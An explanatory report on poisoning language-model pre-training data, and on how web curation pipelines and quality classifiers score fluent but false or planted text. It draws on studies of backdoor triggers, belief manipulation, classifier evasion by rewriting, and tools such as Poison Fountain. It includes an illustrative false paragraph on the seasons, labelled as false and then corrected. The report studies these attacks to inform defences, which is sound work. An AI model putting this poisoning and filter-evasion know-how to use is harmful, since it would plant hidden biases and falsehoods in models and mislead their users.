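# Well-written poisoned training text and what data-quality filters can catch

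## From web page to training text, and what poisoning means

A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the ones before it. Developers usually train one in two stages. Pre-training covers trillions of tokens, most of them from the public web. Post-training then turns the model into a chatbot using a much smaller set of example conversations and ratings. Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The web is an easy place to do this because anyone can publish there and people read only a tiny fraction of what developers collect.

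Developers turn crawled web pages into training text through a sequence of steps called a curation pipeline. One of the later steps is often a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document so that developers can decide whether to keep it. This step removes a great deal of spam and gibberish, but it can miss poisoned pages because they can be fluent, orderly and informative in tone. A classifier that gives such a page a high score is working as intended.

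### The steps between a crawler and a training set

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has run since 2007. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in detail how crawled pages become training text. Working at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, they built an English dataset of 15 trillion tokens and tested their choices by training small models that differed only in their training data. Other teams filter and deduplicate in their own ways, but according to *FLUX* (2026), which presents a newer pipeline, the core design is largely the same everywhere.

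The first step is extraction, in which a program strips menus and other boilerplate from the archived HTML to leave the main text. Small models trained on carefully extracted text did clearly better than those trained on the archive's own text-only files. The FineWeb pipeline then drops adult sites using a blocklist of web addresses, and keeps only pages that fastText, a light and fast text classifier, scores at least 0.65 for English. About 40 per cent of extracted documents pass the English check, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), which adapts the pipeline to other languages.

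Rule-based filters then check simple surface features of a page's text. Penedo and colleagues collected over fifty statistics, such as average line length, on a better and a worse sample of the web. They looked for values at which the worse sample dominated, and confirmed the useful ones by training models. This produced three new rules, which remove a document if 12 per cent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if 10 per cent or more of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Competently written prose passes all three rules, which together removed about 22 per cent of tokens in the test crawl.

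Deduplication removes copies, usually with MinHash, which condenses each document's five-word sequences into a short fingerprint and groups documents whose fingerprints partly match. FineWeb's settings target pairs that are at least 75 per cent alike and keep one randomly chosen document per group. Someone who posts the same article on a thousand sites therefore gets far fewer than a thousand copies into the data. A page that stays online through several crawls can still appear several times, because FineWeb deduplicates each snapshot separately after finding that deduplication across all of them gave worse models.

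The quality classifier runs only at this stage. For FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a rubric that favours school-level teaching. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the grades and ran it over the whole dataset. They kept pages that scored 3 or more, which cut the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. This filtering raised a small model's score on ARC, a test of school science questions, from 46 to 57 per cent.

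Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, instead trained a fastText classifier to separate random web pages from instruction-style answers and popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They kept the 10% of documents that most resembled the answers and posts. This method took little compute and beat every alternative they tried, including asking a language model whether each document was helpful. They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for choosing data. So "quality" here means only that a model trained on the text does well on benchmarks. According to a footnote in *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an earlier open dataset, "quality filter" is a poor description of what such filtering does.

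Some filters also remove text for its content. Dolma's pipeline, for instance, drops sentences that a separate classifier scores as toxic. But no step in any of these pipelines checks statements against an outside source to see whether they are true.

The newest fully documented example is *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Its counts show roughly how much text is removed and at which stages.

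| Stage of the Olmo 3 web data | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on address, length, symbols, repetition, spam and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of passages that recur across documents | 9.7 billion |
| In the final mix, after selection by topic and quality score | 3.15 billion |

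About one document in eighty reaches training, and the crude rules account for most of the loss. The score does more at the end than admit or reject. The Olmo team sorted the pages on each topic into twenty tiers by score, dropped low tiers where a topic had text to spare, and repeated the best pages, up to a ceiling of seven copies. If a poisoned page landed in a top tier, the model could train on it several times over. (Some developers add rewriting, in which a language model rephrases web text into cleaner prose before training. The Olmo team did this with mathematical web pages for a later phase.)

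### Belief manipulation and backdoors

An attacker can get text into this stream because anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or fill a website of their own, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They cite a conservative estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that a well-timed attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia just before the site publishes one of the periodic copies that developers download. Zhang, Rando and colleagues assume a fairly weak attacker, who can add documents up to some small share of the training data but does not know the model's architecture, cannot choose the order in which training uses the documents, and cannot influence post-training. Post-training data is harder to poison, since developers often check it by hand.

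Poison of this sort comes in two main kinds. The first, belief manipulation, makes a model favour a false claim or a chosen product without needing a special cue. Suppose a maker of garden pumps commissions a few hundred well-written buying guides that falsely claim its pumps last twice as long as any rival's. A model trained on them would recommend that brand to anyone who asks about pumps.

A backdoor is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when a certain cue, the trigger, is present. Suppose some local-history articles mention an invented spring fair and then always praise one bank. A model trained on them compares banks impartially for nearly everyone but recommends that bank when a customer mentions the fair. The trigger here is an ordinary phrase, but much of the research uses an odd string of characters, which is easier to study and to spot.

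The false belief is easier to notice than the backdoor. A tester who asks about pumps has a reasonable chance of seeing it, but one who does not know about the fair may ask the other model thousands of questions and find nothing wrong. Backdoors also seem to need few documents, since about 250 were enough in one widely cited experiment.

The planted text reads well in these invented examples of both kinds, but poisoned text doesn't have to. Zhang, Rando and colleagues wrote all their poison as transcripts of chats between a user and an assistant, and for one of their backdoors the assistant's half was random characters. A rule-based filter or a quality classifier has much more to detect in such text than in a buying guide.

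### Changing text to pass, and text that passes as it is

Filter evasion means deliberately changing a document so that a classifier accepts it when it would otherwise have rejected it. The term "evasion" comes from computer security, where NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of stray road markings that mislead a driverless car. Evasion acts on a finished system while it runs, whereas poisoning acts on data before training, and NIST (2025) lists them separately in its taxonomy of attacks. An attacker who gets poisoned text past a curation filter does both, evading a finished classifier in order to corrupt the training of another model.

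Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how easily this works. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, keeping the information and changing only the presentation, and then scored both versions with three educational classifiers. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5 to 7 per cent of pages rose from a score of 2 or below to 3, the usual cut-off, or higher. They call this a critical vulnerability and warn that malicious actors could use it to promote an agenda. The warning assumes that poisoned text is text the filter would otherwise have stopped.

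Opponents of AI run services such as Poison Fountain to spoil training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that services of this type answer crawlers with text and code that read normally but are factually or logically wrong. Such a page needs no disguise. If it scores well, it does so for the same reasons as an accurate page of the same standard, so even a classifier that no rewording could fool would presumably let it in.

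The line between the two cases is slightly blurred. An attacker can run a public classifier on ten drafts and post the one with the best score, which looks a little like evasion even though no draft was rejected. A workable test is whether the filter would have kept the text as first written for its purpose. If so, there was no evasion, whatever the attacker hoped for.

### Three propositions

The suspicion that well-written poison makes evasion a side issue breaks down into three claims:

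1. Quality classifiers score a document's form. Its truth and its writer's intent do not enter the score.
2. Some poison that works already has good form, and so passes with no evasion.
3. A classifier's resistance to evasion therefore matters less, as protection against poison, than people assume.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Rubrics, training labels and the scores given to fluent falsehoods show what classifiers measure. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues write that current pipelines rely on a strong assumption that surface quality is linked to content, and that nobody had tested this assumption on fluent text that is deliberately wrong. The claim about effective poison requires testing the same documents for both whether they pass the filters and whether they poison the model, because the documents that pass might not be the ones that work.

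The last claim is comparative, and the other two support it less strongly than the "therefore" suggests. "Some" might be a tiny share. If nearly all planted poison is clumsy and needs a disguise to get through, then a classifier that can detect disguised poison is valuable, even though a careful attacker can evade it. Settling the matter would require estimates of how much poison a stronger classifier would stop and how much other defences would stop.

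Text that passes a filter does not necessarily poison the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) study the two questions separately in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They estimate the chance that a comment planted on a web page ends up in the training set, and in a different experiment they train models on known amounts of poison to see what it does. They state that inclusion alone does not show an effect. Zhang, Rando and colleagues put their poison straight into the training data, after the filters, so their results show what poison can do once it is there, but not whether it would have got through.

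### Shared filters

Many developers rely on the same handful of public datasets and classifiers for this work. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz name Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models that depend on classifier-based filtering. According to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, the classifier from DataComp-LM filtered the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a dataset of openly licensed text, uses an adapted version of that classifier with a very low threshold for keeping text. Other teams build on existing data, as *GneissWeb* (2025) does with FineWeb, or copy the method. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), the developers of an Arabic model had a language model grade 100,000 pages from 0 to 5 and trained their own classifier on the grades. If the original filter misses a kind of bad text, datasets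 and classifiers derived from it are likely to miss it too, although a different threshold can change which pages get through.

Attackers can also use the public tools to test a page before posting it. Graf and colleagues think this makes developers with open data more exposed. They think developers of models for smaller languages are more exposed too, because the same amount of text makes up a larger share of the web in those languages. They add that nobody has yet measured how much the extra information helps attackers. The large commercial laboratories mostly keep their curation secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those pipelines check text for truth, which the open ones do not.

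## What quality filters reward

The claim that quality classifiers score a document's form and ignore its truth is the easiest of the three to check. Hugging Face published the rubric behind its educational filter, other developers have described how they built theirs, and several groups have tested the finished classifiers on altered or planted text. The published designs mostly support the claim, but in the tests, scores depended heavily on a page's subject as well as its style.

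### The FineWeb-Edu rubric

Penedo and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B an additive rubric. The model adds a point for each of five criteria the page meets, justifies the total in up to 100 words and then states it. They tried several formats, and this one worked better than having the model pick a single grade from a list of categories. They pitched the rubric at school level to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

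| Point | What earns it | Faults the page may still have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic | Advertising, irrelevant material |
| 2 | Some matter that bears on education | Superficial, disorganised, incoherent |
| 3 | Suitable for teaching, introduces key concepts from school curricula, coherent | Gaps, some extraneous material, concepts too hard for the age group |
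| 4 | Highly relevant at school level, clear and consistent style, substantial content such as exercises with solutions | A little irrelevant material |
| 5 | Outstanding for teaching, detailed reasoning, easy to follow, thorough | None |

A muddled page can score two points, but the third requires coherence. The usual cut-off is 3, so the filter keeps roughly the pages that cover school subjects coherently.

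None of the criteria mentions accuracy, sources, authorship or date. The closest is the requirement, for the third point, that the page be suitable for teaching. A strict grader could withhold that point from a page full of errors, and Llama 3 70B may sometimes have done so, since it has learned a good deal of school-level science. But Penedo and colleagues judged the grading by how well a model trained on the selected pages performed, which does not show whether the pages were accurate.

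The following paragraph is an illustration, invented for the purpose, and its main claims are false.

> Seasons are the yearly changes in weather caused by the Earth's distance from the Sun. The Earth follows an oval path called an orbit. In June and July it passes through the part of the orbit nearest the Sun, and the extra heat produces summer. Six months later it reaches the farthest point, and winter follows. The whole planet therefore has summer at the same time. Students can model this by holding a thermometer at two distances from a lamp and comparing the readings.

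The seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis. The Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, when it is winter in Norway and summer in New Zealand.

Scored by hand, the paragraph gets 3 or 4 points, and the filter keeps the page at either score. It gets the first two points for giving basic information on a school topic, and the third for being coherent and introducing a concept that every primary syllabus includes. The fourth is arguable, because the style is clear and there is an exercise, but one paragraph is hardly substantial. It doesn't qualify for the fifth. A correct paragraph of the same length, with the tilt instead of the distance as the explanation, would get the same points for the same reasons.

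A real score could differ from this one. The mistake is common, so Llama would probably detect it and might deduct a point. It would be much less likely to detect a false date in the history of a small town, because it may have no information to check the date against. A program other than Llama also scores the whole web.

### How a large model's grades train a small classifier

The small model that Penedo and colleagues trained on Llama's grades consists of an existing embedding model and a linear regression. The embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. According to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, it has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), against Llama's 70 billion, and takes at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words, at a time. The linear regression multiplies each number in the list by a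 weight and adds up the results to give a score. Training on 410,000 of the graded pages adjusted only the regression's weights, until the scores came close to Llama's grades. Penedo and colleagues then rounded each score to a whole number, so a cut-off of 3 lets in anything that scored about 2.5 or higher.

Whether a page is true could affect such a score only through the embedding, and the effect there is probably small. Correcting "June" to "January" in the paragraph on the seasons doesn't change its subject, vocabulary or style, so the numbers in the embedding should hardly change. A weighted sum of those numbers can hold very little of the knowledge of astronomy Llama had when it graded the pages.

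The documentation page for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* compares the classifier's scores with the language model's grades on 46,867 pages. The pass rates below are calculated from the counts in that comparison.

| Language model's grade | Pages | Share that the classifier scores 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,694 | 0% |
| 1 | 26,512 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 10,322 | 7% |
| 3 | 3,407 | 55% |
| 4 | 807 | 87% |
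| 5 | 125 | 86% |

The classifier comes within one point of the original grade on 99 per cent of pages, but most pages are graded 0, 1 or 2, and the errors cluster around the cut-off. It passes 62 per cent of the pages that the language model graded 3 or higher, and 24 per cent of the pages it passes were graded lower. Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score of 82 per cent at this cut-off (F1 combines the share of qualifying pages that a classifier passes with the share of passed pages that qualify). On the published counts, F1 for the kept pages alone is about 68 per cent. The higher figure seems to be an average that includes the score for rejected pages, which are much easier to recognise. Hugging Face attributes most of the classifier's disagreement with the original grades to noise in those grades.

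A page that the large model would grade at exactly 3 has a roughly even chance of being admitted, whether or not its content is true.

### The DataComp-LM and Nemotron-CC classifiers

DataComp-LM trained its classifier without a rubric, using about 400,000 documents, half of them instruction-style answers and Reddit posts and the other half ordinary web pages. The classifier uses fastText, which learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word, averages the vectors across a document and computes a score from the average. A high score means that the page's wording resembles the answers and posts more than ordinary web pages.

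Reddit users may well vote for accurate explanations more often than for wrong ones, so the chosen examples may favor accuracy somewhat. That preference is unlikely to survive the averaging, because a wrong explanation in the same friendly register uses nearly the same words as a right one. The developers also tried Wikipedia as the example of good text, and models trained with that filter had an average benchmark score of 35.7, against 41.0 with the Reddit version. Volunteers check Wikipedia's facts far more carefully than anyone checks a Reddit thread, but a developer who picks filters by benchmark results, as nearly all do, would still choose the Reddit version.

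Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested two classifiers derived from Nemotron-CC, a large training dataset that NVIDIA refined from Common Crawl. The classifiers, NemoCurator Mixtral and NemoCurator Nemotron, use the same 110-million-parameter embedding model as the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Judging by their names, they learned from grades given by two other language models, Mixtral and Nemotron-4. If so, all three filters share a general method as well as a small base model, and a weakness in that base model could show up in all of them.

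*Gaperon* is an exception to the claim about truth. It used a language model to grade pages as low, medium or high quality, and its criteria, which followed an earlier NVIDIA classifier, included factual reliability.

### Subject and register

An educational filter selects partly by topic. Penedo and colleagues grouped samples from FineWeb and its filtered version, FineWeb-Edu, by subject. Pages on education and teaching, and on history, culture and politics, made up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, while pages on business, finance and law, on entertainment, and on travel and property made up a smaller share. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found a similar pattern when they sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subjects and scored 20,000 from each. Science pages scored among the highest, and at a cut-off of 3 or 4 some subjects were heavily over-represented.

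Quality filters also favor some registers over others. Penedo and colleagues measured how well models trained on the two datasets predict other kinds of writing, using perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. Training on the filtered set lowered perplexity on research papers from 32 to 23, but raised it from 24 to 30 on ordinary Reddit threads and roughly doubled it on two collections of tweets. The educational filter had evidently removed a lot of casual writing.

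This affects which poisoned text can pass without a disguise. The falsified buying guide for garden pumps would be unlikely to pass the FineWeb-Edu classifier, however well written, because it is about shopping. A false account of a town's founding, written to the same standard, would be much more likely to pass. Educational filters tend to pass good prose on a suitable subject, so good prose alone is not always enough. The DataComp-LM classifier is not based on a school curriculum and might score the pump guide higher, though no published score shows whether it would.

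### What harm filters look for

Besides scoring quality, many pipelines filter out harmful content. These filters mostly look for sex, abuse and illegality, as FineWeb's blocklist and Dolma's toxicity classifier do, so they may miss poison that contains none of these. According to Penedo and colleagues, the older dataset C4 excluded any page that contained a word from a list of bad words, and MassiveText, the training set for the Gopher model, used Google's SafeSearch to remove explicit pages.

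Newer projects use more detailed labels. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 122 million documents from German academic institutions' websites for 18 properties. These include content quality, information density, educational value, audience level, commercial bias and content safety, but not factual accuracy. The labels for content safety problems are "mildly concerning", "NSFW", "harmful" and "illegal".

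Commercial bias would give the pump manufacturer more trouble than any other property, since it comes nearest to the writer's motive, but it is an imprecise filter. In two large general collections of German web text, the same model labelled 35 per cent of documents as heavily or purely marketing, against 4 per cent with any safety concern. A developer who dropped everything with the marketing label would lose about a third of the documents and might still keep a guide that reads like an impartial comparison.

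Educational filters also remove some harmful text by accident. Penedo and colleagues included nine collections of posts from the "manosphere", a group of largely misogynistic online communities, in their perplexity tests. The model trained on filtered text did worse on all nine, by 14 to 33 per cent, presumably because its training data contained less of that kind of writing. But it also did about 25 per cent worse on ordinary Reddit threads, so the filter more likely removed the posts for their forum style than for their opinions, and an orderly essay with the same opinions might pass. None of these filters is designed to detect anything in the false paragraph on the seasons.

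### The Wikipedia-style rewriting test

Published rubrics and training recipes show what developers aimed for. The rewriting experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gives more direct evidence of what the finished classifiers respond to, because it was meant to change only the presentation of each page. They used Qwen 2.5 72B to rewrite the pages, with instructions to add nothing new and stay within 10 per cent of the original length.

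| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Pages lifted from 2 or below to 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7 per cent for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, but the body gives 6 per cent for that classifier and over 7 per cent for NemoCurator Mixtral. The version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 has the same mismatch. The figure in the abstract is most likely Mixtral's, and 6 per cent is the number to use for FineWeb-Edu, though the difference matters little. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also warn that automatic rewriting is noisy and that all the percentages are approximate.

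In Hugging Face's comparison, the classifier passed about 7.5 per cent of pages. If the pages in the rewriting test initially passed at a similar rate, another 6 per cent would nearly double the intake. But the rewriting rescued only about one rejected page in fifteen. The rest still failed in an encyclopedic style, because a change of style doesn't give a subject to a page about nothing in particular. Presentation moves the score by 0.3 to 0.4 points on average, but most of the score depends on other things.

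In these examples, rewriting raised the scores of informal pages but not of a page that already scored well. A lesson plan on binary code, the kind of page the classifier was trained to find, scored 4.17 before rewriting and 4.15 after. A chatty review of a cup of chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3. The rewritten review would now enter the training set, though it contains no more information than the original. A blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from just below zero to 1.79 and would still fail the filter.

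Average scores rose in all 26 subjects. FineWeb-Edu had the smallest average gain of the three classifiers, but it did worst at a stricter cut-off of 4, where it wrongly passed about 1 per cent of the rewritten pages.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that earlier projects rewrote only text that had already passed the filter. Rewriting text before filtering it would help weak pages pass, regardless of who wrote them or why.

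The experiment also roughly compares human and machine prose, since people presumably wrote most of the originals and a language model wrote every rewrite. But the model always imitated Wikipedia, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from machine prose and how much from the Wikipedia style. A machine rewrite in no special style would have separated the two.

The two versions of a page are also not designed to differ in truth. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not score a true and a false version of the same page, which would test the claim directly. Quality scores for the deliberately wrong text from Poison Fountain come closer to such a test.

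### Human raters and the language model's grades

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also tested whether the small classifiers' weakness came from the classifiers themselves or from the grades they had learned from. They had people grade 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu rubric, with three raters per document. The human scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly later version of the original grader. That gap is large on a scale where one point often decides whether a page is kept, and the researchers conclude that much of the classifiers' weakness comes from the language model's grades.

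The 0.77 is hard to generalise because of how the sample was chosen. It came only from documents whose classifier score had changed most under rewriting, which are by construction the ones where style misleads most. It was then spread evenly across the language model's grades. Fewer than one page in ten on the real web gets a grade of 3 or more, so the sample contains far more highly graded pages than a random one would. Some of those pages will have got their high grade by luck, and any second grader, human or machine, would tend to put them lower. Part of the 0.77 could come from this effect. The raters were master's students on a language-processing course, not teachers, and the paper doesn't report how well they agreed with one another.

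Even taken at face value, the gap concerns educational value, not accuracy. The students used the same five criteria as the language model, so they too could have given points to a false but well-organized page. More careful human grading would lower the tea review's score, but not necessarily that of the paragraph on the seasons.

### Benchmark questions hidden among web pages

Developers sometimes find that the questions they use to test a model are already in its training data. While investigating this, the Gaperon team ran an experiment that is relevant to any kind of planted text. They took 35 items from three well-known benchmarks: 15 from MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), 10 school maths problems from GSM8K and 10 very hard science questions from GPQA. They made each item a separate document containing the question, any answer choices and the solution. They then mixed these with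 99,965 ordinary FineWeb pages, scored all 100,000 documents with four classifiers and checked where the planted items ranked.

The DataComp-LM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5 per cent. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked them high, though less consistently. Gaperon's own classifier, which was trained on grades for general quality, did not rank them markedly higher than other text. The Gaperon team attributes the high rankings to solved questions resembling what the first two classifiers learned to find, which was short, direct answers for DataComp-LM and teaching material with exercises for FineWeb-Edu. They also observed that the classifiers that produce the strongest models from a given amount of data tend to rank benchmark items highest.

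Filtering can let such documents through and also make them a larger share of the data. If a filter keeps a share *s* of all pages and a larger share *t* of one kind, that kind becomes *t*/*s* times as common as it was before. The Gaperon team calculates that when a filter keeps the top 5 per cent, an item that always passes becomes about 20 times as common. At DataComp-LM's own setting, which keeps 10 per cent, the factor is 10. The filter would also raise the share of any poison that resembles the favoured kind of text. How much an attacker gains from this depends on whether the effect of poison is determined by its share of the training data or by the number of poisoned documents, since filtering raises the share but adds no copies.

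Thirty-five documents is a small sample, and the GPQA items did less consistently well than the others. The team also estimate that 24 per cent of MMLU questions appear word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, which used the DataComp-LM classifier, against 1 per cent for OLMo 1, which did not. This fits their account, but the two datasets differ in other ways, and the matching method produces some false positives. All the planted items came with correct solutions, so the experiment did not compare true and false versions. Repeating it with wrong answers marked as right would come close to that comparison and take very little work.

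### Filters gain mostly by removing bad text

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found evidence against the usual explanation of why quality filtering works, which is that it finds web pages resembling a trusted collection, such as Wikipedia or a set of good answers. They trained classifiers to separate various trusted sets from general web text, kept the highest-scoring pages, and trained small models of 350 million parameters on them. Stricter filtering generally improved the models on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. If the usual explanation were right, stricter filtering should also have made the models steadily better at predicting the trusted text. For most of the trusted sets, their predictions improved at first as filtering got stricter, then got worse. With the strictest filters, some models predicted the trusted text less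 well than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

The reason lies in how such a classifier computes a score. For an ideal classifier, the score of a document *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *p*_trusted(*x*) / (*p*_trusted(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*)),

where the two *p* terms are the probabilities of finding that document in the trusted set and in the general web. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. A document scores well by being likely in the trusted set and also unlikely on the ordinary web, so the filter pushes away from typical web text as much as it pulls towards the trusted kind. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this with a rival method that does imitate the trusted set. When the trusted set was a curated collection of answers, the rival gave better predictions of that collection and lower scores on the benchmark. Their advice to developers is to treat quality filtering mainly as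 a way of removing bad data at scale.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the scores track real quality. They built text of known quality by scrambling the words of some documents, and found that models trained on cleaner mixtures usually predicted the dirtier mixtures better too, as expected if the cleaner text was of higher quality. Ranking pages by classifier score produced no such pattern. They conclude that the scores mostly capture similarity of style or subject. Most of these experiments used small models and a single benchmark, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on grades on a scale, to which the formula does not strictly apply. Still, the result agrees with the rewriting test and the topic counts.

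Quality filters are described as removing text that is noisy, badly formatted or uninformative. Clumsily written poison fits that description, but carefully written poison does not, so the filters' main benefit largely doesn't apply to it.

Under the formula, an ideal classifier would give a lower score to a false statement that is common on the web and rare in the trusted set. That might apply to an old misconception like the one about the seasons. But real classifiers are weighted sums over embeddings or averaged word vectors, and they have little capacity to store individual facts. A newly invented claim about a town or a product appears in neither set, so even an ideal classifier could judge it only by its style and subject.

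## Poisoned and false text found on the live web

Some people already publish false text, hoping language models will learn it. Their output is a better test of quality filters than pages that researchers have reworded or invented. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues collected the output of three such tools, one built to spoil training data and two built to waste crawlers' time, and ran it through published curation pipelines. There is less evidence on two better-known cases, Wikipedia hoaxes and a network of pro-Kremlin news sites, and it is more about how false text lasts and spreads than about how filters treat it.

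### Poison Fountain

Website owners who use Poison Fountain set their servers to pass AI crawlers' requests on to the service, which generates new faulty text or code for each one. Citing an anonymous source in *The Register*, Futurism reported at the project's launch in January 2026 that its members work for major US AI companies. The service's Reddit forum looks more like the work of one person. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer wrote over half of the posts there and announced eleven new versions of the generator between February and June 2026.

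Reddit users disagree about whether such tools work. In 11 of 43 threads with testable claims about the tools' output, users claimed that it gets past pre-training filters, and in 16, users expected the filters to remove it.

In August 2026 the researchers collected 2,000 responses from the live service, 98 per cent of them unique. They classified 968 as text and 1,003 as code, and set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable. In a sample of 50 text documents, 41 imitated technical documentation and 7 read like news.

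Three members of the team then checked 322 documents by hand. They counted a document as defective if it contained a false factual claim, broken logic, a call to a nonexistent programming function, or misuse of a real one. By majority vote, 219 documents (68.0 per cent) were defective, with similar rates for code (66.5 per cent) and text (69.6 per cent). The annotators' Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement. One news item described a baseball game involving a team that does not exist, and a piece of documentation gave advice about a version of the Python programming language that nobody has released.

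Real documentation contains mistakes too, and the team reports no audit of ordinary pages under the same criteria, so the 68 per cent has no baseline. Broken logic was the most common fault in the text documents, appearing in 62.7 per cent of them, but the printed example is a phrase with its words in the wrong order on an otherwise fluent page, which is closer to garble than to a persuasive falsehood. Fabricated facts, which matter most for the claim that well-written poison passes filters unchanged, appeared in 41.8 per cent of the text documents.

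### Code in the StarCoder2 pipeline

The study's clearest result is for code. The pipeline that prepares training data for StarCoder2, an open code model, drops near-copies, automatically generated files, and files with overly long lines or too few letters and digits. It kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0 per cent of raw files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 95.3 per cent of a sample from The Stack, an already curated collection.

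Before filtering, 66.5 per cent of the audited files were defective. Of the files that remained afterwards, 65.2 per cent were defective, so the pipeline removed sound and faulty code at about the same rate. Slightly more sophisticated checks would not have helped much, because 99.7 per cent of the files have valid syntax. Only 3.0 per cent refer to a library that a checker cannot find, compared with 10.0 per cent in The Stack, so a filter that rejected such files would have removed a larger share of real code than of poisoned code.

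StarCoder2 takes its data from code repositories, while Poison Fountain serves web pages. The test therefore assumes that someone uploads the code to a public repository. Zhang and colleagues mention a tool that already automates the uploading, but they did not measure how much of the code reaches public repositories.

### Text in three web pipelines

For text, the outcome depends heavily on the filtering pipeline. The researchers reproduced the FineWeb and DataComp-LM pipelines and the older one behind C4, then ran Poison Fountain's text and several kinds of real text through each.

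| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw pages that pass the language check | 33.2% | 46.8% | not reported |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survives FineWeb's filters less than half as often as English pages from the raw crawl do, and C4's about equally often. English pages are the fairer comparison. The text survives both pipelines more often than the raw crawl as a whole, but only because nearly three quarters of the raw pages are not in English and the pipelines drop them for that.

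One rule accounts for 97.2 per cent of the removals of Poison Fountain's text. It requires most of the words on a page to contain a letter, so a page full of symbols and numbers may fail. C4 doesn't use this rule. To see whether the rule was reacting to the errors, the team ran 2,000 pages of genuine documentation, of matching length and from seven open-source projects, through the same filters. FineWeb kept 0.3 per cent of the genuine documentation and 1.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's imitation of it, so the imitation was removed because of its genre.

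The study does not report how often the rest of Poison Fountain's text, which is mostly news-style prose, survives FineWeb, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The sample of 50 suggests that about 82 per cent of the text is documentation, and 1.6 per cent of that survives. For 13.0 per cent of all the text to survive, about 65 per cent of the rest must survive. The small sample makes this estimate loose, but fluent prose with errors in it probably passes FineWeb's filters at least as often as ordinary English pages do.

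There is no sign that the filters pick out the faulty documents. FineWeb's pipeline kept 27 of the 158 audited text documents, and 23 of those 27 (85.2 per cent) were defective, compared with 69.6 per cent before filtering. With so few documents, the rise could be chance.

The 0.1 per cent survival rate in the DataComp-LM column means that about one of the 968 documents passed the filter. This is little evidence that the pipeline can pick out bad text, because it rejects nearly everything, good or bad. In the controls, it kept only 0.2 per cent of raw pages and 1.2 per cent of pages that FineWeb had already accepted.

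### Crawler tarpits

A crawler tarpit serves crawlers an endless maze of generated pages to use up their time and bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues tested two, Iocaine and Nepenthes. When they crawled a local copy of Iocaine up to a limit of 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses were still waiting to be crawled. A matched ordinary site ran out of pages after 395 requests.

Iocaine's pages contain titles, metadata and links, but no article. Nepenthes writes its pages with a Markov chain, which chooses each word according to what tends to follow the preceding words in a sample text, so the result sounds right for a phrase or two but makes no sense as a whole. Between 0 and 7 per cent of the pages from these two tools got through, depending on the pipeline. Nepenthes pages pass nearly all the simple checks on length, symbols and common words, because their sentences are built from real prose. In the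 DataComp-LM pipeline, the learned classifier removed them, catching incoherent text that the counting rules had missed.

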